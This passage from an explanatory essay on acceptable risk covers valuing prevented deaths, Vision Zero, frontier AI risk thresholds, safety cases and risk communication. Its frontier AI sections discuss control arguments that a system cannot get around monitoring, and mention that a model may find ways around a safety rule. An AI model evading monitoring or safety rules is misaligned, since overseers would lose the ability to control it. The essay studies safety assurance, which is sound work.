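Cost-benefit analysis and ALARP calculations both need a money value for preventing a death. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* (2026) gives £2,264,000 for a fatal injury at work, in 2025 prices. Of this, £1,694,000 represents the loss of life, and the rest covers financial costs such as lost production. Using the full £2,264,000 raises the benefit of preventing the 20 deaths from £6,684 to £11,320.

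Economists usually derive the value of preventing a death from what people would pay for small changes in risk, not from what someone would pay to escape certain death. If 100,000 people would each pay £20 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay £2 million to prevent one death on average. Rich people can afford to pay more, so a regulator who uses the same average for everyone has decided that rich people's lives should not count for more.

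The best argument for stating a monetary value for preventing a death is that people's spending decisions imply one even if they refuse to state it. If one ministry spends £10 million per death prevented while another rejects measures that would cost £1 million for each, moving money from the first to the second would save more lives. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public appraisal guidance* recommends wider use of such values to make decisions more consistent.

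Intuitions about large accidents can be unreliable. HSE's guide for new staff describes spending £1 million to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people as "obviously proportionate". But if the explosion had the same probability as in the chemical plant example, the benefit of preventing the deaths would be about £85,000, even at the 2025 value. Even multiplying that benefit by 10 would not justify the £1 million.

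The total can also hide who gains and who loses. A plant that earns its owners £5 million and imposes an expected loss of £3 million on its neighbours passes a simple cost-benefit test, even if the neighbours receive nothing and never agreed to the risk. HSE objects that cost-benefit analysis sets no upper bound on risk and leaves out moral considerations other than the balance of costs and benefits, so it uses the method only below a fixed level of risk.

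Analysts must also decide how much future lives count. At the usual *discount rate* for British public spending, 3.5% a year, preventing a death in 25 years would be worth 42% as much as preventing one today. HSE uses 1.5% for health and safety benefits because people value safety more as they become richer. At that rate, the figure is 69%.

### Zero as an aim

In 1997 the Swedish parliament adopted Vision Zero, the long-term goal that nobody should die or suffer serious injury in road traffic. According to the Swedish Transport Administration's *This is Vision Zero*, people already take this standard for granted at work and in rail, sea and air transport. The policy accepts that accidents will happen and cars will be damaged, but it requires planners to design roads so that accidents do not kill people.

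Sweden has built roundabouts, which slow traffic and change the angle at which cars collide, and has let towns lower speed limits to 30 km/h. It has also rebuilt many main roads with three lanes and a barrier between the two directions, which cuts deaths on those roads by about 80%. Road deaths fell 59%, from 541 in 1997 to 221 in 2019. Cars also became safer over those years, so the total does not show how much of the fall Vision Zero caused. The effect of the barriers is stronger evidence that the policy saved lives.

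Critics call Vision Zero's goal irrational because no country with ordinary traffic is likely to reach it, and because pursuing it at any cost would take money from hospitals and other ways of saving lives. *Wizja zero jako paradygmat bezpieczeństwa ruchu drogowego* (Bany, 2019) acknowledges the policy's influence on road safety but raises serious doubts about it as a theory. *The Vision Zero Handbook* (Edvardsson Björnberg, Hansson and colleagues, 2023) replies that the approach has repeatedly reduced deaths where governments applied it systematically and treated every serious crash as a failure that must not happen again. Hansson also distinguishes a vision from a target, which should be achievable because it is part of the plan for what to do next. A vision can be useful even if nobody fully achieves it, because it can inspire long-term work whose details people settle along the way.

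Hansson rebuts the claim that an unreachable goal must be useless: a doctor can reasonably aim to lose no patients. His argument does not settle how much to spend on safety, and a road authority with money for one barrier still has to choose the road where it will save the most lives. Vision Zero therefore allows planners to compare costs, but not to treat the remaining deaths as a fair exchange for mobility.

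Supporters of zero targets at work also argue that if a company with five serious injuries one year sets a target of two for the next, each worker may conclude that an injury is acceptable as long as the total stays within the target. A target of zero avoids this. But if managers punish any departure from zero, workers may hide their injuries, and the company will then know less about its dangers.

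### Risk and capability thresholds for AI

Developers of *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose models, have mostly set *capability thresholds* rather than *risk thresholds*. A capability threshold is an ability that requires extra safeguards once a model has it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) lists several, such as OpenAI's "High" threshold for hacking, which includes automating entire operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of harm. For example, a company might decide that a model must not raise the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than 0.1 percentage points.

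Developers can test a model's abilities before release, but the harm it could cause also depends on who uses it and how well the targets defend themselves. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats capability scores as inputs to a risk estimate rather than measures of risk.

Risk thresholds would let a company apply the same standard to hacking and biological weapons, and stop it from deciding what is acceptable after seeing the results. The main objection is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably, because there have been few incidents to learn from. A company that must stay below a limit also has a reason to produce low estimates. One remedy is to ask separate assessors about each step towards a harm, such as acquiring a biological agent and releasing it. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies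 first decide how much risk is tolerable, then use that level to help set capability thresholds, and make decisions mainly by those thresholds.

The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports that experts disagreed about how much AI developers can learn from nuclear power and aviation. Some pointed out that AI changes quickly and has too many uses for anyone to foresee all the risks. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when its regulators began to discuss thresholds. The experts agreed that thresholds involve value judgments, which a precise probability can hide.

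### Marginal risk and its baseline

People commit cyberattacks without AI too, so developers often consider only a model's *marginal risk*, the risk it adds. Marginal risk has to be measured as an absolute amount, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. It also needs a baseline, which could be a world without AI or a world with all the models already available.

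Suppose the yearly chance of a certain attack is 1% without AI, and each company may add up to 0.3 percentage points. Five companies release models one after another, and each model adds 0.2 points. If each company counts the earlier models as part of the baseline, all five stay within the limit, but the chance of an attack doubles to 2%. If the baseline were instead a world without AI, the second release would exceed the limit, because the first two models together add 0.4 points.

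A developer can fairly argue that withholding a model prevents little harm if an equally capable one is already public. Moonshot used a similar argument when it compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with closed models. But Koessler and colleagues warn that if every company reasons this way, each can use the others' recklessness to excuse its own. A regulator could prevent this by fixing the baseline for comparison or limiting total risk.

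### What developers and the law have specified

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve developers on 65 criteria from established risk management. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. On defining a tolerable level of risk, Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16%, xAI 13%, and almost all the others below 10%. No company stated both a severity of harm and the probability of that harm it would accept. OpenAI, for example, defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not state how likely such harm would have to be before the company stopped.

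The scores measure written commitments, so a company could be more or less careful than its policy. The benchmark also comes from SaferAI, which carried out the study, and another assessor might weight the criteria differently. But anyone can check whether a policy contains a probability. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that emerging practice in frontier AI often departs from established risk management.

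The European Union's AI Act sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk. For systems it classes as high-risk, such as some medical software, Article 9 requires that someone judge the remaining risk acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must assess and reduce that risk, and can demonstrate compliance by signing a code of practice. Companies that sign must send the EU's AI Office a safety framework. They must also define their own risk tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, and explain why they consider the remaining risk acceptable.

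California's SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it. A company that sets a strict, precise limit is therefore easier to fine than one that promises only to avoid "unacceptable" risk.

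## How a safety claim is specified and argued

A hospital that sets a precise limit still has to state what the limit applies to. Nobody can check a claim that its X-ray program harms "no more than 1 in 200" without knowing what counts as harm and which people are being counted. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote argument templates for autonomous systems for Britain's defence laboratory, note that a claim such as "the system is adequately safe" is too vague for evidence to support or refute directly.

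### A specification for the X-ray program

The entries below show what a testable claim might contain. The figures are invented.

| Part of the claim | Entry for the X-ray program |
|---|---|
| Harm | A patient with pneumonia becomes critically ill in the waiting room before staff notice |
| People exposed | Adults with pneumonia who are waiting for a doctor |
| Conditions of use | The current version and threshold, the department's two X-ray machines, and a nurse's check of the waiting room every 30 minutes |
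| Limit | At most 1 in 200 of these patients suffers the harm after the program fails to flag them |
| Confidence required | 95% |
| Evidence | A test on 600 local patients with pneumonia, and records of 200 who waited without priority |
| Fallback | If an image comes from another machine, or no score arrives within five minutes, a nurse decides the patient's place |
| Signal that withdraws the claim | Ten or more missed cases among 100 consecutive patients with pneumonia, or any death in the waiting room |
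| Person who accepts the residual risk | The hospital's medical director |

Because the limit applies to harm rather than missed cases, the hospital cannot meet it by using an accurate program while cutting the nurse's rounds. The table covers only one hazard. Another is that patients without pneumonia may wait longer because the program moves others ahead of them, and this hazard needs its own limit.

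Choosing the withdrawal signal involves the same trade-off as choosing a decision threshold. Suppose the hospital can tolerate a miss rate of 5% and withdraws the program if it misses ten or more cases in a group of 100 patients. A program with a 5% miss rate would still reach ten misses in about 3% of groups, and the hospital would withdraw it needlessly. If the rate rose to 15%, the program would reach ten misses in about 94% of groups, but at 10% it would do so in only 55%. Lowering the trigger to seven misses would detect the change sooner but cause more false alarms.

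*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) calls the person in the last row the "risk owner". This person either accepts the remaining risk or commits more resources to reducing it. Naming the risk owner in advance prevents the developer and the hospital from each assuming the other has decided.

### Design rules for unforeseen failures

A specification covers only the harms and conditions that somebody thought of. Engineers also follow design rules that offer some protection when the specification is incomplete, and Hansson describes four that are common to many fields.

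The first is inherently safe design, which means removing the hazard. Guide 51 also puts this first, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. Ziosi and colleagues explain that a protection built into the product will probably keep working, whereas guards can fail and people may not follow instructions. The hospital could apply the rule by letting the program move patients forward but never remove anyone from the queue.

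A *safety factor* is extra strength expressed as a multiple. An engineer who uses a factor of 2 designs a bridge to carry twice the greatest expected load. A *safety margin* is a fixed added amount, such as the minimum distance between aircraft. The German railway engineer August Wöhler recommended a factor of 2 for tension in the 1860s, and engineering standards now specify different factors for different kinds of failure. According to Ziosi and colleagues, developers should also include a safety margin under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, to allow for weak tests and for abilities that improve after assessment, but they often leave it out.

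Automatic shutdown stops a system when a device fails or the operator loses control. For example, a train's dead man's handle stops the train if the driver falls asleep. Automatic shutdown works only if the system is safe afterward. A stopped train usually is, but the Ariane 5 rocket was not safe after both of its measuring units shut down in flight. When the X-ray program shuts down, the department relies on the nurse's judgment again, so it has to keep enough nurses who can still rank patients without the program.

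The fourth rule is to use several independent barriers. Sweden plans to put its nuclear waste in copper canisters, surround them with clay and bury them deep in rock. Hansson notes that the usual risk calculations would not require all three barriers. The extra barriers are there in case the copper fails in a way nobody included in the calculations, since the clay and rock might then still hold the waste.

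### Lifeboats for an unsinkable ship

Hansson uses a thought experiment about an "unsinkable" ship to test how far a designer should follow such rules when calculations weigh against them. He would install lifeboats even at a calculated cost of over $1 billion per life saved, because the calculation might be wrong.

The objection to the lifeboats is that the same money could save many more people elsewhere, such as on roads without crash barriers, and those people matter as much as a ship's passengers. An economist could add that the calculation should include the chance that it is mistaken. Suppose the lifeboats cost $10 million over the ship's life and would save 1,000 people if it sank. If the chance of sinking is 1 in 100,000, the lifeboats save 0.01 lives on average, at $1 billion per life. If there is also a 1% chance that the design has a serious flaw, which would raise the chance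 of sinking to 1 in 10, the lifeboats save about one life on average, at roughly $10 million. If the chance of such a flaw is only 1 in 10,000, the cost is about $500 million per life.

On this view, lifeboats need no special rule because a complete calculation will show whether they are justified. But the result depends almost entirely on the chance of a flaw, which nobody knows, so a shipbuilder who had to guess it could justify either including lifeboats or leaving them out. Hansson doubts that a calculation can accurately correct for the possibility that it is wrong.

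Lifeboats are a favourable example for Hansson because they help no matter why the ship sinks, and they cost little compared with the ship. His reason also applies to a second set of lifeboats, and a third, so engineers cannot use it to decide when to stop. Extra equipment can also cause accidents, as the zirconium did at the Fermi reactor. The argument is a good reason not to omit a whole type of protection because of one very low estimate, but engineers still need to compare costs when deciding how much of it to buy.

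### Claims, arguments and evidence

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces the idea to disasters such as the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. The basic parts of a safety case are *claims* about the system, *evidence* such as test results, and *arguments* for why the evidence supports the claims.

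Hawkins illustrates the method with an insulin infusion pump. The main claim is that the pump is "adequately safe for routine use". The writer first defines the terms. A design document identifies the pump, the user's guide defines routine use, and "adequately safe" means that every hazard is as low as reasonably practicable. The project's list of hazards contains dangerously low blood sugar, dangerously high blood sugar and infection, so the writer divides the main claim into three smaller ones, then keeps dividing until evidence can support each claim directly.

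For the X-ray program, part of a safety case could run as follows:

- **Main claim:** At most 1 in 200 patients with pneumonia becomes critically ill unnoticed after the program fails to flag them.
- **Argument:** Two things must happen for this harm to occur. The program must miss the patient, and the patient must then become critically ill before staff notice. The risk is therefore the miss rate multiplied by the share of missed patients who suffer the harm. If these are at most 5% and 10%, the risk is at most 0.5%, or 1 in 200.
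- **Claim A:** The program misses at most 5% of patients with pneumonia. **Evidence:** It missed 18 of 600 in the test, which gives an upper bound of 4.7%.
- **Claim B:** At most 10% of missed patients become critically ill before staff notice. **Evidence:** This happened to 8 of the 200 patients who waited without priority, which gives an upper bound of 7.7%.

Each bound comes from a method that gives too low a figure at most 2.5% of the time. One or both bounds are therefore too low at most 5% of the time, which gives the 95% confidence that the specification requires. With 20 bounds, each would need 99.75% confidence to guarantee 95% overall.

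A reviewer should then look for *defeaters*, or reasons to doubt the case. A *rebutting* defeater is evidence that a claim is false, such as an audit in which 40 of 200 missed patients became critically ill unnoticed. An *undercutting* defeater weakens the link between the evidence and the claim. Here, the 200 records date from before the hospital installed the program. Nurses may now pay less attention to patients without a flag, so the old records may no longer support claim B. The hospital could hide the flags from the nurse who checks the waiting room, then collect new records.

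The 95% figure does not account for this doubt, because it covers only chance variation in the two samples. Some researchers have proposed ways to calculate confidence in a whole safety argument, but *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* reports little evidence that the results are trustworthy. Supporters usually offer an example with a plausible answer instead of testing the method experimentally.

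### When the conclusion comes first

In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft was lost over Afghanistan even though it had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and found that it had missed the main dangers. He still supported the method, concluding that a properly prepared safety case would have prevented the loss. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* cites the accident as an example of a "paperwork culture", in which employees spend their time writing elaborate safety arguments and do little to make the system safe.

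The engineer Nancy Leveson has argued that safety cases encourage *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for evidence that supports existing beliefs. A team whose job is to show that a system is safe may overlook signs that it is not. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research suggesting that producing a safety case without this bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins take the concern seriously, but reject objections that assume engineers write safety cases only at the end of development.

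Leveson wants the writers of a safety case to try to show that the system is unsafe. Hawkins's method includes a similar search for problems. The team proposes one level of the argument, looks for challenges to it, and deals with them before continuing. Independent reviewers later examine the whole case. These checks make problems harder to ignore, but a team under pressure to release a product can still choose weak challenges.

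### Safety cases for frontier AI

In 2024 two groups proposed safety cases for the most capable AI systems. One of these proposals, *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), describes four kinds of argument that a system will not cause a catastrophe, and compares them to reasons a robber will not steal a diamond.

| Argument | Why the diamond is safe | What the developer has to show |
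|---|---|---|
| Inability | The robber is a baby | The system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting |
| Control | The robber is in jail | The system and its users cannot get around restrictions such as monitoring |
| Trustworthiness | The robber does not steal | The system behaves well even when it could do serious harm |
| Deference | The head of a security firm vouches for the diamond's safety | AI advisers that have earned trust judge the system safe |

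To support an inability argument, testers choose safe tasks that stand in for steps towards a catastrophe, train the system on them, and check that it still fails. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely on the later arguments as systems became more capable. It is already hard to argue that a model is unable to hack, because some models can exploit flaws in real software.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence, and assumes that a system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. In its sample objective, the system must have less than a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The sample also allows for limited improvement after release, including a year of better prompts and supporting software. If the system improves more than that, the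 developer must write a new case.

No developer could demonstrate the 1-in-10-million figure from accident records, since the rule of three would require 30 million system-years without an accident. The sample instead relies on an argument that the system lacks certain dangerous abilities. That argument would have to be extremely reliable to justify such a low figure. Buhl and colleagues offer the sample only as an illustration.

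An alternative to a safety case is a set of fixed rules, such as a list of compulsory tests. Rules are easier for outsiders to check and usually cheaper to follow, but they can become outdated, and regulators may not know which tests are adequate. With a safety case, developers have to find suitable methods and justify them, and regulators need enough expertise to judge the result. There is little empirical evidence that safety cases make systems safer, although most practitioners consider them effective.

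Feakins and colleagues object that both proposals take the name "safety case" from engineering but too little of the practice. Engineers start a safety case when they start a design and maintain it until the system goes out of use, whereas the AI proposals concentrate on the decision to release a finished model. They contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions made throughout development, where testing is only one step. Unless AI developers adopt such methods, the record of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power gives little reason to expect safety cases to work for AI.

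This criticism applies more to Clymer and colleagues, who focus on deployment and mention training decisions only as a possible extension. Buhl and colleagues do say that developers can use a safety case throughout a system's life. Still, some protections can only be added early. Developers who want a model never to learn certain facts about dangerous biology have to filter the text before training, and if they start the safety argument at release, it is too late to do this. Feakins and colleagues' own example therefore includes evidence from development, deployment and later monitoring.

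Engineers can often predict from physics how a change to an engine will affect its strength. AI developers know much less about how a change in training will affect a model's behaviour, so a careful record of their decisions is weaker evidence of safety than it would be for an engine.

The groups also disagree about how to counter one-sided arguments. Clymer and colleagues recommend that independent experts write a "risk case" against the system, which regulators would review alongside the developer's safety case. They also want auditors to keep checking the system after release and revoke its certification if new evidence undermines the safety case. Feakins and colleagues reply that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. These objections are reasons for caution, but they do not show that reading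 both would be unhelpful.

In Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, Ryan Greenblatt argues that writing a safety case makes researchers think like advocates. He expects the effect to be worse at AI companies because they probably would not stop if they failed to produce a good case. He prefers a published *risk report* that collects evidence on both sides, including incidents and staff interviews, along with comments from independent reviewers.

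The main objection to risk reports is that they may shift the burden of proof. When evidence is scarce, "the company cannot show that this is safe" suggests stopping, whereas "nobody has found compelling evidence of danger" suggests continuing. Greenblatt agrees that developers should bear the burden, but expects a focus on safety cases to produce bad ones. He suggests including a safety case in the risk report, where reviewers can criticise it. This seems sensible because it still requires a positive argument for safety without letting that argument determine which evidence people see.

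Writing a safety case can also reveal problems. One expert quoted in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* concluded while working on one that developers may need a varied group of AI models whose faults do not overlap, an idea the expert would not otherwise have considered. But a safety case cannot rule out dangers that nobody has identified. Ziosi and colleagues warn that safety cases could create a false sense of safety, and leave open whether the method suits a technology that changes so fast.

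### Firm guarantees alongside probabilities

Touzet and colleagues point out that a safety case does not replace working out how accidents could happen, because its writers look for enough evidence to support a claim and may leave many routes to harm unexamined. The researchers reviewed nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine two kinds of risk analysis.

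In a *deterministic* analysis, engineers assume that a severe event happens and check whether the system can withstand it. An airliner, for example, must still be able to climb safely if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off, however unlikely that is. In a *probabilistic* analysis, they estimate how likely and how harmful many different sequences of events are. Nuclear engineers may examine thousands of sequences, including combinations of equipment failure and human error that a short list of severe events would omit. Industries differ in how much they rely on each method. The US Navy's submarine safety programme does not accept probability estimates as evidence for certification, because nobody can verify them.

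Touzet and colleagues propose the same combination for advanced AI, with firm guarantees against the most severe harms and probability estimates for the rest. They argue that the probability of some harms must be zero, which no guarantee can quite achieve. Passing the engine test shows only that the aircraft can survive one specified event under stated assumptions, so a crash is still possible.

They acknowledge that even limited guarantees are difficult for current AI. A general-purpose model has too many uses for anyone to list every possible serious accident in advance, the model may find ways around a safety rule, and developers cannot directly test a catastrophic loss of control. They therefore call for more research into AI systems whose safety people can prove.

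For simpler systems, designers can sometimes put the guarantee outside the part that learns. The hospital could add a timer that moves any patient who has waited two hours to the front of the queue, whatever the X-ray program's score. Programmers could verify this rule without understanding the neural network, but the hospital would still estimate how often the network misses pneumonia. It would also need to estimate how often all its doctors are busy, because the timer guarantees a place at the front of the queue but not an available doctor.

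## How remaining risk is communicated

Once the medical director has accepted the X-ray program's remaining risk, the hospital has to describe that risk to patients and staff. Many patients would take "safe," the easiest description, to mean that the program has no risk.

ISO/IEC advise standards writers to replace the words "safe" and "safety", wherever possible, with the product's purpose. A "safety helmet" becomes a "protective helmet", and a "safe" floor covering becomes a "slip resistant" one. The new name is more informative because it identifies the accident and describes the product only as resistant to it. ISO/IEC (1990) had already noted in the first edition of the guide that such names often do not need the word "safety".

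The current guide explains "safe" less carefully, as a state of protection from recognised hazards "that are likely to cause harm". A reactor meltdown is unlikely, but few people would call a reactor safe if it had no protection against one. The guide's formal definition, freedom from risk that is not tolerable, works better because it also covers rare disasters.

### A poor notice and a better one

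Suppose the hospital puts up a notice: "Our AI system is safe and detects 97% of pneumonia cases." Patients cannot tell from this how often anyone comes to harm, or whether they would be better off without the program. A more useful notice might read:

> About 1,000 adults with pneumonia come to this department each year. We expect the program to miss about 30 of them. About 1 of those 30 will become critically ill before staff notice, and the yearly average could be as high as 4. Before the program, this happened to about 40 in every 1,000 pneumonia patients. Our figures assume that a nurse checks the waiting room every 30 minutes and watches patients without a flag as closely as before. If you feel worse while you wait, tell a nurse.

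All the figures except the yearly number of patients come from the hospital's invented safety case. The program missed 3% of patients in the test, and 4% of patients who waited without priority became critically ill unnoticed, so the estimate is 1,000 × 0.03 × 0.04 = 1.2 patients a year who are missed and become critically ill unnoticed. Using the upper bounds for the two rates, 4.7% and 7.7%, gives 3.6. The comparison still favors the program, because the new figure leaves out patients who were flagged but deteriorated anyway. The hospital should add them once it has the records.

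A notice about remaining risk specifies which people or events each number refers to. In *Risk Communication*, Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer describe a psychiatrist who warned patients that the antidepressant Prozac carried a 30% to 50% chance of sexual problems. The psychiatrist meant that 30 to 50 of every 100 patients would have a problem, but many patients thought something would go wrong in 30% to 50% of their own sexual encounters.

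People also need to know the alternative to accepting a risk. EHS Today describes safety practitioners who considered a NASA requirement that a spacecraft lose its crew in no more than 1 in 10,000 missions. They overwhelmingly called that risk unacceptable but could not agree to recommend ending space flight.

Reports that found no harm also need to include how much harm the investigators could have detected. Hansson (2000), in *Seven Myths of Risk*, imagines a chemical that raises the rate of lung cancer from 10% to 10.5% among 1,000 exposed people. The five extra cases would be hard to detect because the number of cases in such a group typically varies by nine or ten by chance, whereas five cases of an otherwise very rare liver cancer would be obvious.

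### Frequencies and percentages

A flagged patient may also misread the 97% in the first notice as their chance of having pneumonia, when it is the share of patients with pneumonia that the program flags. Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer show how to avoid this confusion with *natural frequencies*, which are counts of people in an imagined group.

Doctors were much more likely to interpret a positive mammogram correctly when they received counts instead of percentages. In the example, 0.8% of women have breast cancer, a mammogram detects 90% of cancers, and 7% of healthy women also test positive. Doctors who received these percentages often answered that a woman with a positive result has a 90% chance of having cancer. The correct answer is about 9%. Of 1,000 women, 8 have cancer and about 7 of them test positive, as do about 69 of the 992 healthy women, so only 7 of the 76 women with a positive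 result have cancer.

*Using alternative statistical formats for presenting risks and risk reductions*, a review by Akl, Oxman and colleagues, supports this for screening and diagnostic tests with moderate-quality evidence. But none of the comparisons in the review measured what people went on to do.

### The 1995 pill scare

In October 1995 Britain's Committee on Safety of Medicines warned that "third-generation" contraceptive pills carried twice the risk of blood clots in the veins of the previous generation. The committee sent the warning in 190,000 letters to doctors, pharmacists and health officials, and to the media. Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer give the absolute figures.

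| Group | Women with a clot, per 20,000 |
|---|---|
| Not taking the pill | 2 |
| Taking a second-generation pill | 3 |
| Taking a third-generation pill | 6 |
| Pregnant | 12 |

The risk doubled, but this meant 6 clots instead of 3 among 20,000 women. A rise from 3,000 to 6,000 would also have been a doubling. Someone who wanted to play down the difference could count the women without clots instead, since changing back to the older pill raises their number from 19,994 to 19,997, or by 0.015%.

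Even this corrected version omits the length of time the risk covers. *Ischemic Stroke in Women* reports a yearly risk of 2 to 3 per 10,000 pill users from more recent research, which suggests that the figures are for one year. The same review cites a later analysis that found the newer pills carried 1.7 times the risk of the older ones.

Official figures in The Independent's *Abortions rise by 8 per cent after contraceptive pill scare* show 177,225 abortions in England and Wales in 1996, over 13,500 more than the year before. In *Making sense of health statistics*, Gigerenzer (2009) blames the wording of the pill warning and argues that absolute figures would not have caused such a panic. He estimates the cost to the health service at £4–6 million, but his entry with Gaissmaier gives £46 million. The larger figure would work out to about £3,400 per extra abortion, so the smaller one seems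 more plausible.

Prescription records show that more women switched to older pills than gave up the pill after the October 1995 warning. In *The impact of the October 1995 'pill scare' on oral contraceptive use*, Martin, Hilton and Kerry (1997) analysed the records of 100 general practices. Six months after the warning, the proportion of women on any pill had fallen by only 3.5%. Women already taking a second- or third-generation pill had stopped no more often than in the same months a year earlier. Older pills rose from 20% to 48% of prescriptions for pill users.

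Some pregnancies may therefore have come from mistakes in switching, which Martin and colleagues thought future warnings should mention. Others may have come from women who stopped for a few weeks or never started. Without a comparison group that received the absolute figures, nobody can say how many abortions better wording would have prevented. Akl and colleagues found experimental support for a narrower claim, that people may perceive a risk reduction as larger, and are more likely to be persuaded by it, when it is stated in relative rather than absolute terms.

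Experts can misread relative figures too. Gigerenzer reports that a third of 150 gynaecologists misunderstood the claim that screening cuts breast cancer deaths by 25%. Most of that third thought screening would save 250 of every 1,000 women screened, when the best estimate was about 1 in 1,000.

### The appeal of zero

People often value eliminating a small risk more than making a larger reduction elsewhere, a preference known as *zero-risk bias*. In *Attitudes Toward Managing Hazardous Waste*, Baron, Gowda and Kunreuther (1993) asked people to rank three plans for cleaning up two waste sites, one causing 8 cases of cancer a year and the other 4. Two plans each prevented 6 cases a year, while the third prevented only 5 but made the smaller site completely clean. Even though the third plan prevented fewer cases, 42% of respondents ranked it above at least one of the others.

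Outside a survey, people can have good reasons to prefer eliminating a risk. The authorities can stop monitoring a clean site, and removing a hazard protects people even if experts have underestimated it. But the survey gave the number of cases each plan would prevent, and the third plan would prevent the fewest. An official who announces that a plan "eliminates the risk at the second site" should therefore add that total cases will fall from 12 to 7, and that another plan would cut them to 6.

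### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

The hospital admits in its notice that the yearly average could be 4 instead of 1. Many scientists and officials fear that such admissions make them look incompetent. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 2020).

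In the first experiment, 1,122 people read about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in the UK. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a note that the number could be "somewhat higher or lower". The table shows their average trust on a seven-point scale.

| | Estimate alone | With a range | With the vague sentence |
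|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the report's writers | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

The range made no statistically significant difference to either kind of trust, while the vague sentence lowered both. Across the four online experiments, however, the range slightly reduced trust in the number, by 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.55 for the vague sentence. On the BBC site, 1,531 readers each saw one of three versions of a real article about unemployment. Those who read that the rate was 3.9% "(between 3.7% and 4.1%)" considered the figure less certain but trusted it and the statisticians as much as other readers did.

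Readers may keep trusting a number without having understood the range given with it. In one experiment, halving or doubling the range's width had no significant effect on how uncertain people thought the number was. Adding only the word "estimated" did not make a number seem uncertain. Van der Bles and colleagues point out that a small loss of trust in a number may be reasonable if people had not realised it was uncertain.

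Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated the test with 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants read that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points out of seven and had no significant effect on trust in its source. A vague sentence about the uncertainty lowered trust in the number by 0.26 points and trust in the source by 0.12. In a second study, with 2,309 people in the UK, the vague sentence reduced trust only in the number.

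Other results conflict with these. Kerr and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who saw a range for future COVID-19 deaths trusted scientists less than people who saw a single number. In *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding*, a margin of error combined with plain language made information seem less trustworthy to Norwegians, but the effect on Americans was smaller and not significant. Van der Bles and colleagues found that people's views on immigration did not change how they reacted to uncertainty about migration figures. But *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* (Dries, McDowell and colleagues, 2025) reports that prior beliefs do matter.

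Reviews that pool many studies broadly agree that communicating uncertainty changes credibility or trust little, if at all. Guo, Liu and Chen (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, found that admitting gaps in knowledge slightly increased credibility (by 0.09 standard deviations), while reporting disagreement among experts slightly reduced it (by 0.12). Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, found no overall effect in 28 studies, 23 of which had null results. They also criticise the field for using fictitious communicators in most experiments and for inconsistent control groups, some of which read a claim of certainty while others read nothing about uncertainty.

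An average near zero can also hide opposite reactions. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reviews research in which between 25% and 49% of people saw ranges as signs of honesty and competence, while between 8% and 20% saw them as signs of dishonesty and incompetence.

Most of these experiments measured trust immediately, but a communicator who sounds certain may lose trust later. In *When evidence changes*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues had 800 people read a fictitious health authority's announcement that a new vaccine had no link to heart inflammation. Admitting uncertainty at the start protected the authority against a loss of trust when the finding later changed. A study cited in *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* found the same pattern when a vaccine proved less effective than a government had first stated.

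A researcher interviewed in Undark's *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024) questions whether more trust is the right goal. Following the philosopher Onora O'Neill, the researcher argues that trusting someone untrustworthy is harmful. If the hospital's program were missing far more patients than the notice stated, a notice that reassured everyone would be worse than one that made them ask questions.

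### Disclosing the values behind the numbers

The better notice still omits the judgments that produced its numbers. Patients cannot tell from the notice how many false alarms the hospital was willing to accept to avoid one missed pneumonia, or who waits longer as a result. There are two ways to disclose these judgments.

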